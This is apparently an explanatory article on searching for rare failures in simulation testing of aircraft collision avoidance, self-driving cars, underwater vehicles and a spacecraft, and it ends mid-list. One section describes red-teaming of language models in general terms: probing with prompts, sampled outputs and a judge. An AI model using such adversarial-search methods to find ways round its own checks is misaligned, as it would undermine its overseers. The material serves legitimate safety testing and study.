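# Searching for Rare Failures: Simulation Testing in Aerospace and Driving, and Red-Teaming of AI Systems

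## What is a rare failure, and why do random tests miss it?

Simulation testing checks a control system, such as an autopilot or a self-driving car's software, by running it inside a computer model of its surroundings and recording whether it fails. Engineers rely on it because real tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. The system mostly works by the time they run these tests, so the remaining failures are rare. Engineers have therefore developed search algorithms that steer the simulator toward them. People who test chatbots and other AI systems use a related practice called red-teaming, in which they deliberately look for inputs that make the system misbehave.

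Whether a failure counts as rare depends on the testing budget. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs is easy to find when a run takes a millisecond, but impractical to find when each run is a real flight. Rare failures can still cause harm, because a system runs far more often in service than in testing. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 flights will occur about 100 times in ten million.

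### Two aircraft in a simulator

Suppose two aircraft fly toward each other at the same altitude. One carries a collision avoidance system, software that tracks the other aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend. This software is the *system under test*. The tester sets the *initial conditions*, which are the aircraft's starting positions, speeds and headings, and the simulator then advances the encounter second by second. A sensor may misread the other aircraft's altitude, a gust may push one aircraft down, or a pilot may take eight seconds to respond instead of three. Anything the tester can vary during a test is a *disturbance*. A *scenario* is one complete test, including the initial conditions and everything that happens afterwards.

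Failure needs an exact definition too. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a rule for this case: the two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. In the notation of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the rule reads

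$$\Box\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100),$$

where the box means "at every moment", $d_h$ is the horizontal separation and $d_v$ the vertical one. An encounter that breaks the rule is a near mid-air collision. The word "and" matters here. Two aircraft can cross directly above one another without breaking the rule, as long as there is enough altitude between them.

The *failure set* contains every scenario that breaks the rule, however unlikely. A pilot who ignores the advice while the sensor misreads by 300 feet may well cause a near collision, but that combination might not occur at any airline in a century. Engineers estimate how likely a scenario is with a *disturbance model*, a probability distribution over real operating conditions that they build from recorded data or expert judgment.

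Even this small example has a very large number of possible scenarios. If the tester varies four quantities once a second for 50 seconds, a single scenario contains 200 numbers on top of the initial conditions. For simple systems, engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that the failure set is empty. But the proof has to cover every possible run, and Corso and colleagues note that this often does not scale to large systems, such as neural networks with millions of parameters. Testers then treat the system as a *black box*, choosing inputs and observing the outputs without reasoning about the internals.

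### Three things a tester may want to know

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Here $x$ is a scenario, $f(x)$ is the motion the simulator computes from it, and $\psi$ is the safety rule, so $f(x) \notin \psi$ means the motion breaks the rule.

*Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

The separation rule is that a certain bad event never happens, so a single recorded counterexample is enough to refute it. A requirement that some good event eventually happens would be harder to refute by testing, because the event might still happen after the test ends.

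*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure to which the disturbance model gives the highest probability density $p(x)$:

$$\arg\max_{x}\; p(x) \quad \text{such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

Falsification can return a very unlikely case that combines several extreme disturbances, but a team with limited time would rather fix the defect that passengers are most likely to encounter.

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system will fail:

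$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

$\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the scenario is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenarios drawn from the disturbance model. $P_{\text{fail}}$ is therefore the total probability of the failure set. Regulators care about this number because acceptance and certification depend on it.

Answering one of these questions may not help much with another. We can't estimate the failure rate from a single counterexample. The most likely failure can also be misleading, because ten thousand unlikely variants of some other failure may together be more likely.

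### Red-teaming, prompts and sampled outputs

Red-teaming means testing a system by searching for inputs that make it fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the tactical war games of the Prussian military in the early 19th century. The "red" comes from Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security specialists then adopted the term for teams that attack their own organization's networks.

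The meaning of "red-teaming" has widened again with generative AI. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the term often refers to the security of the underlying model, but increasingly also to deliberately provoking the model into undesired or incorrect responses. A US government order, since rescinded, required some AI developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests.

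The term "red-teaming" is so broad that it can be unclear what a given exercise tested. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organizers write down the artifact under evaluation, the threat model, the specific vulnerability they are looking for and the criteria for success. Much of this matches the aircraft example. The artifact is the system under test, and the vulnerability and success criteria together define a failure set. The threat model has no exact counterpart. It describes who might attack and how, which doesn't require the probabilities that make up a disturbance model.

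When the system under test is a language model, the tester's input is a *prompt*, the text the model must answer or continue. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software draws one of them at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The result is a *sampled output*, and the same prompt can produce a different one each time. A *judge*, either a person or another model, determines whether the output counts as a failure, as the limits of 500 and 100 feet do in the aircraft simulator.

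A scenario for a language model therefore consists of a prompt and all the random draws that follow it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, worked on simulated cars and robots, but their notation suits this case well. They write $c(x, Z) = 1$ for a failure, where $x$ is the initial condition that the tester chooses and $Z$ is all the randomness that the tester neither controls nor observes. The failure probability is

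$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)],$$

an average over both. Put a prompt in the place of $x$ and the average runs over the prompts that people send and, for each prompt, over the outputs that the model might draw. The second part is easy to forget. A prompt that yields a harmful answer one time in 200 will look harmless to almost every tester who tries it once.

### The cost of random sampling

The simplest way to test is *random sampling*, or Monte Carlo testing, which draws scenarios from the disturbance model without regard to earlier results. A short calculation gives the expected number of scenarios needed to find a failure.

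Suppose that each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of passing one test is $1-p$, so the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ tests is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

A tester who wants this chance to be at most 5% needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. The same formula works in reverse. After $N$ tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/N$. A thousand clean tests support a bound of 0.3% and nothing stronger. "Confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is also fragile. A single failure among the $N$ tests raises it from $3/N$ to about $4.7/N$.

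Measuring the rate costs much more than bounding it. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by $N$. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Relative to $p$ itself, for small $p$, that comes to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Since $Np$ is the expected number of failures, precision depends only on how many failures the tester collects. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 failures, or about $100/p$ tests. To be within 10% of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs nearly four times as many.

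Uesato and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that was trained to stay on its feet but fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The formulas give a 99% chance that a thousand random tests of this agent would find no falls, and a 91% chance that ten thousand would find none. Even in 110,000 tests, where the expected number of falls is one, the chance of seeing none is 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 330,000 episodes, while training the agent took fewer than 300,000. Evaluations are usually far shorter than training, so most would have found no falls.

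Measuring this agent's failure rate to within 10% would take about 11 million episodes. Random testing needed 77 hours on average to find a first failure, so the full measurement would take about 7,700 hours, or more than ten months. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million episodes because they needed a reliable reference rate for their experiments. That was enough to make two standard errors no more than 20% of the rate.

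The failure rate a tester has to demonstrate depends on the stakes. In an example from the same paper, a car company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should then deploy the car only if the failure rate is below one in 100 million miles, and it needs at least that many test miles to reasonably believe that it is. Driving 100 million miles without a failure would give only 63% confidence that the rate is that low, and 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles.

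### How many miles would show that a self-driving car is safe?

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. Their benchmark was human drivers in the United States. In 2013, crashes there killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

In their least demanding case, they calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without any deaths to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The formula above gives $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or 275 million miles, the figure they report. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

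That assumes the fleet never kills anyone. If its death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. If the fleet's death rate were actually 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result showing that it is safer, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate were only 5% lower, the distance would grow to 215 billion miles.

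The requirement shrinks quickly when the event is more common:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

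Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish that cars are safe through test driving alone and need other methods, including simulation. They also pointed out that safety gets harder to measure as the cars improve, because failures become rarer.

Their estimate is optimistic in some respects. It treats the human rate as known and fixed, although that rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, close to the 2013 figure, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The estimate also assumes that one unchanging system drives all the miles, but developers update their software all the time. Strictly speaking, each new version starts again from zero miles unless there is reason to think that it fails as rarely as the old one.

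Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven about the distance in the first cell of the table. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The question of deaths is still open, because the 275 million miles in the table are enough only for a fleet with no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to more than 430 million. The national death rate also covers motorcycles, trucks and every kind of road, so it is a poor comparison for taxis on city streets. Waymo advises against using national averages and says it has not yet driven enough miles for statistically significant results on fatalities. Most of its analyses pool the miles from all its software releases, because separating them by release would weaken the statistics further.

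### What random sampling does well

Driving in regular service is a form of random sampling, with the real world in place of the disturbance model, and it has worked for the more common kinds of crash. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over its whole mileage that is about 180 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 7%, by the formula for relative error. Safe Home Alabama (2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

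Crashes with a serious injury or a death fall in between. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three, over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely, since they are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to nearly 9 over that distance. But they are enough to show that the rate is below the human one. Detecting a large difference takes far less evidence than detecting a small one, so the very high mileages needed to compare death rates apply mainly to modest improvements.

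Random sampling is often the right tool in a simulator, too. If a system fails one time in 20, 59 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and about 1,900 measure the failure rate to within 10%, so a more complex algorithm is unnecessary.

The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true rate over many repetitions of the whole test campaign. It requires no assumption about where the failures lie. A run of $N$ tests with no failures bounds the combined probability of all failures, including kinds that nobody thought of, provided that the disturbance model can generate the conditions that cause them. But if the model has pilots responding late half as often as they really do, the estimated rate will be wrong, and more tests will make it more precise without correcting the error.

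Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 200 numbers in the aircraft encounter would require $2^{200}$ scenarios, a figure with 61 digits. Random sampling avoids this problem because its standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, depends on the failure rate $p$ and the number of tests $N$, but not on the number of variables. For a given failure rate, ten thousand random encounters give an equally precise estimate whether each encounter has two variables or two thousand.

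Random sampling records whether a test passed and discards everything else the test showed, such as how close it came to failing. An encounter in which two aircraft at the same altitude miss each other by 510 feet counts as "no failure", and so does one in which they never come within five miles of each other. For the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes, nearly all of the tester's effort goes into passed tests, and none of their results affects the choice of the next test.

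## How does a guided search reach failures that random tests miss?

A *guided search* uses the results of earlier tests to choose each new one. Each test gets a *score* that measures how close it came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. Suppose one aircraft starts slightly further north than in the previous test, and the smallest distance drops from 4,000 feet to 3,200. Both tests pass, but because the distance fell, the search might start the aircraft even further north next time.

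*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines search-based testing as an optimization problem in which the tester specifies a system, a range of permitted inputs and one or more functions that score each input. Different fields have different names for this score, including cost, fitness and reward. In the paper's example, the system is driver-assistance software, the inputs are roads, and the score is the furthest the car strays from the center line. A road on which the car strays 80 centimeters is a better starting point for the next test than one on which it strays 10, even if the car stays in its lane on both.

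### A one-in-a-million failure in 34 tests

Suppose a system has three independent parameters, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and fails only when every parameter lies inside its own window of width 0.01. The failure probability is $0.01^3$, or one in a million, so random sampling needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

Now let the simulator also return a score, the sum of the distances from the parameters to the window centers $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$:

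$$s(x) = |x_1 - c_1| + |x_2 - c_2| + |x_3 - c_3|.$$

The tester doesn't know the centers or the formula and sees only the value of $s$. But if $x_2$ and $x_3$ stay fixed while $x_1$ increases, $s$ falls until $x_1$ reaches $c_1$ and then rises. *Golden-section search* works on any curve with a single low point like this. It keeps an interval that must contain the low point and compares tests at two places inside it. If the left test has the lower score, the low point can't lie to the right of the right-hand test, so the search discards that part of the interval. It spaces the tests so that it can reuse the remaining one in the shorter interval. After the first test, each new test therefore cuts the interval to 61.8% of its length.

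Eleven tests shrink the interval to $0.618^{10} \approx 0.0081$. Its midpoint is then at most 0.0041 from the window's center, and the window extends 0.005 on each side, so the midpoint lies inside the window. Searching all three parameters takes 33 tests, and a 34th test at the three midpoints produces the failure.

Golden-section search doesn't help if each test returns only pass or fail, because the two tests inside the interval will almost always both pass, which gives the tester no reason to discard either side. The tester can still avoid repeating tests by trying a grid of 100 values per parameter. This guarantees finding a failure within a million tests, but that is only about three times better than random sampling.

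Even a crude score helps a lot. If each test returns the number of parameters inside their windows, the tester can step through 100 values of one parameter until the count rises, then do the same for the others.

| What each test reports | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Sum of the three distances | 34 |
| Number of parameters inside their windows | At most 300 |
| Pass or fail, on a grid | At most 1 million |
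| Pass or fail, random sampling | 3 million for a 95% chance |

The example favors guided search because each parameter adds its own term to the score, so the tester can tune them one at a time. With ten such parameters, guided search would take 111 tests, while each random test would have a $10^{-20}$ probability of finding a failure. In a real simulator, the best value of one parameter usually depends on the others, and the score may have several low points, some of which are not failures.

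### Scores from distances and from logic

For collisions, testers commonly use the *miss distance*, the distance between the two vehicles when they are closest. More complicated safety rules need a more general method. If the tester writes the rule in temporal logic, a standard calculation converts it into a score called *robustness*, which is positive when the system obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it.

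The calculation follows the structure of the rule. A requirement such as $d_h \ge 500$ becomes the margin $d_h - 500$. Two requirements joined by "or" take the larger of their margins, and "at every moment" takes the smallest value over the whole test. In these terms the aircraft rule is "at every moment, $d_h \ge 500$ or $d_v \ge 100$", so its robustness is

$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

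Two aircraft at the same altitude that pass 510 feet apart score 10, and two that stay five miles apart score 25,900. A pair that comes within 300 feet horizontally and 40 feet vertically scores $-60$, because another 60 feet of vertical separation would have satisfied the rule.

Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can be hard to minimize, because it has sharp corners and because quantities with large values dominate it. Under the aircraft rule, for example, when the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 2,500 for every altitude difference from zero to 2,600 feet, so a search that changes only the altitude within that range cannot lower the score. Testers can rescale the variables, but they may not know the ranges in advance. The survey also describes using a smooth approximation to the formula, or an algorithm that scores each variable separately and selects which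 score to reduce in each round.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search maintains a whole population of scenarios and improves it by imitating natural selection. For the aircraft encounter, it would work like this:

1. Generate, say, 50 random encounters, each a list of starting positions, speeds and later maneuvers.
2. Simulate all of them and record the miss distances.
3. Select parents at random, with a higher chance for encounters that have smaller miss distances.
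4. Combine pairs of parents. A child may take the first part of its list from one parent and the rest from the other, or it may take the average of the two.
5. Change a few numbers in the children at random, then return to step 2.

Combining scenarios is useful when they contain different conditions needed for a failure. If one encounter brings the aircraft to the same altitude and another brings them together horizontally, a child scenario may inherit both features. Random changes introduce values that no parent had.

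A search can use several scores, such as miss distance and speed at closest approach, without merging them into one number. One way is to rank one scenario above another only if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

According to Corso and colleagues, evolutionary methods are not guaranteed to find the best answer, but they have worked well with very large input spaces, including in tests of software that keeps several aircraft apart. The survey also describes a variant that evolves descriptions of failures rather than single scenarios. Each member of the population is a short logical formula about the disturbances, such as "the pilot climbs for at least three seconds after an order to descend". An engineer can learn more from a good formula than from a list of 200 numbers. Each formula's score is the average score of the scenarios that fit it.

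### Searching for the failure boundary

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built its Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) for engineers who test unmanned underwater vehicles. RAPT looks for the *failure boundary*, the edge of the failure set, where a small change in conditions turns success into failure. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a vehicle that has to reach a waypoint past several obstacles. With one obstacle at a horizontal position of 0.80, the vehicle collides. With the obstacle at 0.79, it has room to avoid the collision, but its software estimates that the way around is too long for the remaining fuel and abandons the waypoint.

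A pair of tests like this helps an engineer find the cause, because the two tests are almost identical. It also makes better use of expensive sea trials, since there is little point in repeating a mission that is certain to succeed. RAPT treats any sharp change of outcome as a boundary, including a change from completing the mission to returning early.

The search relies on a *surrogate model*, a cheap prediction of what the simulator would return. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, the dissertation behind RAPT, describes a version that uses only the nearest earlier tests. It begins with a random batch and then rates a large number of candidate scenarios by the formula

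$$M(x) = \sigma_K(x)^g \cdot d_K(x)^v.$$

Here $\sigma_K$ measures how much the outcomes of the $K$ nearest tests vary, and $d_K$ is their average distance from the candidate. The exponents $g$ and $v$ set the balance between the two. A candidate scores highly if its neighbors' outcomes vary, which suggests a boundary, and if they are far away, which means the region needs more tests. RAPT simulates the best candidates, adds the results to its data, and repeats. At the end, it groups the outcomes and pairs each scenario with its nearest neighbor that had a different outcome.

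Mullins used artificial functions with known boundaries to compare this search with a Sobol sequence, a standard way of spreading points evenly through a space. After 1,000 tests of a function with two inputs, 19.2% of RAPT's tests lay close to a boundary, compared with 6.4% of the Sobol tests. RAPT's tests covered 59% of the boundary's length, and the Sobol tests covered 32%. With three inputs and 3,000 tests, 12.2% of RAPT's tests lay close to a boundary, compared with 3.5% of the Sobol tests, and RAPT's tests covered 4.7% of the boundary, compared with 1.3%.

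When Mullins added up to ten inputs that had no effect on the outcome, the basic search did barely better than even spacing. A modified version, which estimates how much each input matters and shrinks the unimportant ones, lost only about 15% of its precision.

Mullins then used the modified version on a simulated underwater mission with 18 parameters, such as the start time and the positions of obstacles, and gave each method a million runs. The adaptive search raised the share of tests on the rarer kinds of boundary by at least 50%, but on average its tests were only about 10% closer to a boundary. In one pair of tests it found, a shorter time window for transmitting data unexpectedly made the vehicle give up earlier on a blocked route, which saved enough fuel to finish the mission. The vehicle then had to cross a forbidden area to get home.

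These gains are far smaller than the factor of 88,000 in the three-window example, partly because the failures were common to begin with. Mullins gave the simulated vehicle poor decision-making so that every type of outcome would occur often. The formula also depends on the early tests having different outcomes. If the outcomes are only pass or fail and no early test has failed, the neighbors all have the same outcome, every candidate rates zero, and the choice among them is arbitrary. RAPT is a good way to map a boundary after the first few failures, but with pass or fail alone it would be no better than random sampling at finding the three windows.

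Noise also weakens the search. Mullins and colleagues added changing ocean currents and navigation errors to the simulator and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. One scenario succeeded completely on its first run, missed an objective on the second and ended in a safety violation on the third. With this noise, the boundary between outcomes becomes a wide band in which either can occur. On an artificial function, RAPT's advantage shrank as the band widened. When the band's standard deviation reached 0.35, the band covered the whole test space, and the adaptive search spread its tests as evenly as the Sobol sequence.

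Mullins and colleagues solved this by returning to continuous measurements. They located boundaries using the vehicle's distances to the waypoint and the recovery point instead of success or failure. These boundaries stayed in place even when navigation errors were so large that the vehicle consistently missed its target. They also corresponded better to changes in the software's decisions, such as turning for home earlier. Many pass-or-fail boundaries, by contrast, only separated a path that touched a forbidden area from a nearly identical path that didn't.

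### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures are always possible: an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any software to avoid the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. Their method treats the choice of disturbances as a *reinforcement learning* problem, in which a program called an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to increase the total. Here the agent controls the surroundings of the system under test. At every time step it picks a disturbance, such as a turn by the other aircraft, and it receives the reward

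$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the test ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the test ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the miss distance, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the disturbance model's probability density for disturbance $x_t$ in situation $s_t$. The reward uses logarithms because the agent adds up its rewards, and the sum of the densities' logarithms is the logarithm of their product. If the disturbances are independent from one step to the next, that product is the likelihood of the whole scenario.

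The sizes of the reward terms determine what the agent learns first. If the miss distance is in feet, a test that ends with a miss of 3,000 feet loses 3,000 points, while making the disturbances a billion times less likely reduces the score by only about 21. The agent therefore looks first for a failure, even one that requires very unlikely disturbances. After that it looks only for likelier versions, because a more severe collision earns no extra reward.

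Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can observe the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues couldn't give their agent full access to it because they were testing prototypes of ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system for airliners. The US aviation regulator had supplied the prototypes as compiled software with hidden internal memory. Lee and colleagues therefore used *random seeds* as the agent's actions. A seed is a number that initializes a computer's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same "random" values. The agent picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance and move forward one step. The simulator then returns only the likelihood of the step, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. To return to an earlier moment, the agent restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led to it.

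Nearby seeds have no more in common than distant ones, so the agent can't improve a seed by changing it slightly. It can only learn which sequences of seeds lead to good results. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search for this, an algorithm that builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried. Each round has four steps:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow seeds that are already in the tree. At each point, choose the seed with the highest value of
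$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$
where $Q$ is the average total reward that followed this seed, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of visits to this point. The second term favors seeds with few trials, and $c$ sets its weight.
2. If a point has few seeds for its number of visits, add a new random one and try it. With the settings in the paper, a point with 100 visits can have about 25 seeds.
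3. On reaching a point that is not in the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards, update the averages along the path, and save the sequence if its total is the best so far.

Once the aircraft have begun to converge, random continuations tend to end with them passing closer together. This raises the branch's average score, so the search returns to it more often. Randomly chosen seeds produce disturbances with exactly the probabilities in the disturbance model, so the third step is ordinary random sampling from a more promising starting point.

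Lee and colleagues tested this method and random sampling on 100 encounters, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, most of them combinations of several unlucky maneuvers. Random sampling found none at any of the time limits. Because the comparison was based on time rather than the number of simulations, it includes the extra work of maintaining the tree. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later replaced the tree with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. This method found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it found them more efficiently.

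The same algorithm can also compare two systems, which helps engineers check whether an update has introduced a weakness. Lee and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator on the same seeds, one with the new system and one with an older system. The agent receives the failure bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one does. The miss distances enter the reward with opposite signs, so the agent looks for encounters that bring the aircraft together under the new system and keep them apart under the old one.

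### Initial conditions and what happens afterwards

RAPT and adaptive stress testing vary different parts of a scenario. In the underwater study, RAPT set 18 numbers before the mission began and changed nothing after that. Lee and colleagues drew each encounter's initial conditions from a statistical model of US air traffic, held them fixed, and searched only over what the pilots did next. Searching over initial conditions finds situations that the system can't handle even if nothing unusual happens later, while searching over later disturbances finds sequences of events that make the system fail from a given start. The second kind of search may find nothing because no failure is reachable from that start.

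A longer test leaves room for more disturbances, but the number of initial conditions stays the same. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) tested software for small self-driving race cars from one fixed start. Every second, the tester could make the opponent drive 20% slower or 20% faster than its software intended. After a minute, there are $2^{60}$ possible sequences of speed changes, more than a billion billion.

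The search saves the simulator's state as it goes, so it can resume from any earlier moment without restarting the race. It describes each state by two numbers, the tested car's progress around the track and the opponent's lead. It then picks a random point on this two-dimensional map, finds the closest saved state, simulates one second with each option and saves the results. The map covers only gaps of up to 5% of the track, with either car ahead, because overtaking happens when the cars are close.

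Random choices usually led to a crash in the first few turns or left the cars far apart, so random testing seldom covered overtaking later in the lap. For one of the five driving programs in the study, random testing found an average of 2 crashes in the second half of the track during 2,000 seconds of simulated driving, while the map-based search found 219. The difference was smaller over the whole track, where the map-based search found 1.4 to 4.7 times as many crashes as random testing, depending on the program.

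An engineer can combine the two kinds of tuning by using one search to choose promising starting conditions and another to look for failures from each of them. The starting conditions need their own check for realism, though. Lee and colleagues found one near collision but could not explain how the aircraft would have reached their initial positions.

### When the score leads nowhere, or to the wrong place

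A guided search depends on its score, so it has no direction where the score is flat, meaning that changes to the test don't change the score. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a study of automatic tests for ordinary software, traced many flat areas to conditions in the code that are either true or false. The search could then reach some parts of the code only by changing the test at random. Pass-or-fail scoring causes the same problem in the three-window example.

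In adaptive stress testing, removing the miss distance from the reward can steer the search away from failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that the agent still earns rewards for likely disturbances, which seldom cause failures, so it may learn to produce uneventful tests. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. In simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, it found failures without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

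A score that varies smoothly can also mislead. Good racing software routinely drives close to the edge of the track, so a small distance to the wall is as much a sign of normal driving as of danger. Bak and colleagues rejected robustness scores for this reason and used the two-number map instead. Mullins also avoided a single overall score, arguing that scoring functions are notoriously hard to design and usually suit only one system.

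Even an accurate score can have many *local optima*, points where every small change makes the score worse although a failure exists elsewhere. Two aircraft might pass 600 feet apart because the collision avoidance system ordered a climb just in time. Any slight change to the encounter increases the distance, so a search that accepts only improvements stops there. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey by Corso and colleagues, sometimes accepts a worse test. If the new test's miss distance is larger by $\Delta$, the search accepts it with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$ per foot, it accepts a test that is 100 feet worse 37% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, about 1 time in 22,000. Raising $\beta$ over time makes the search accept fewer worse tests as it proceeds. Another approach uses one model of the score to choose a region and a second model to search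 within it, then moves to a new region when the improvements stop.

A search that finds a failure may keep finding the same one, because minimizing a score does not push the search out of a region where the score is already low. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to find crashes that the car could not have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures. DoFuzz, a tool described in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), ranks tests by a freshness score that favors new kinds of behavior.

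Repeated failures can make a search look more productive than it is. For one of the racing programs, Bak and colleagues found 254 crashes with their guided search and 83 with random testing. When they grouped crashes that happened at nearly the same place on the track and counted each group once, the totals fell to about 31 for the guided search and about 28 for random testing.

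## What has guided search found in aircraft and spacecraft?

Engineers have used evolutionary search to test autonomous vehicles since at least the early 1990s. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) ran a vehicle's control software in a simulator and used a genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary search, to choose which faults to inject. They used it to find the smallest set of faults that degraded the vehicle's performance and the largest set the software could tolerate without a significant loss.

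An engineer can see from the smallest harmful set how few faults it takes to cause harm. If that set contains a single fault, the vehicle has no backup for that part. The largest tolerable set lies near the failure boundary, on the safe side. Like any evolutionary search, this one is not guaranteed to find the true smallest or largest set.

### The Dawn spacecraft

NASA's Dawn spacecraft launched in September 2007 to visit Vesta and Ceres, two large bodies in the asteroid belt. Its fault protection software had to detect broken equipment and respond without waiting for help from the ground. Engineers tested it on a ground testbed by injecting a fault at a chosen phase of the mission.

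*Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms* (Barltrop, Clement and colleagues) describes how a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a genetic algorithm to choose tests automatically. Each scenario specified a mission phase, an area of the spacecraft, a type of fault and a detail of that fault. Each scenario's score was a weighted sum of warning signs, such as whether the spacecraft had exceeded its resource limits. To keep the search from settling on one kind of scenario, the team reduced a scenario's score when the population contained many similar ones.

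A test took about two hours, so the testbed could run at most 360 a month, enough for 24 generations of 15 scenarios. Some combinations were impossible, for example a fault paired with a mission phase in which the conditions for it never occur. A planning program could reject these within tens of seconds, which avoided a two-hour test each time.

Dawn's engineers had already run every test in a reduced set of single-fault scenarios, in roughly random order, so Barltrop and colleagues could replay the search on the recorded results without using the testbed. They did this 1,000 times and measured how soon the search found the four tests with the worst outcomes. For the first 15 tests, the search did no better than random selection because its first generation was random, but after that it did clearly better.

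In the replays, the search reached high scores quickly, but when the team ran new tests, it could not be sure that a high score meant a flaw in the spacecraft. The team had hoped for at least 1,000 scenarios over three months, but a bug in the testbed kept ending runs at random, and the trial produced only 94 new scenarios in two weeks. Some tests also gave different results when repeated.

To interpret the 94 results, Barltrop and colleagues looked for features that had spread through the population at least twice as often as chance would predict. These pointed to three groups of problems:

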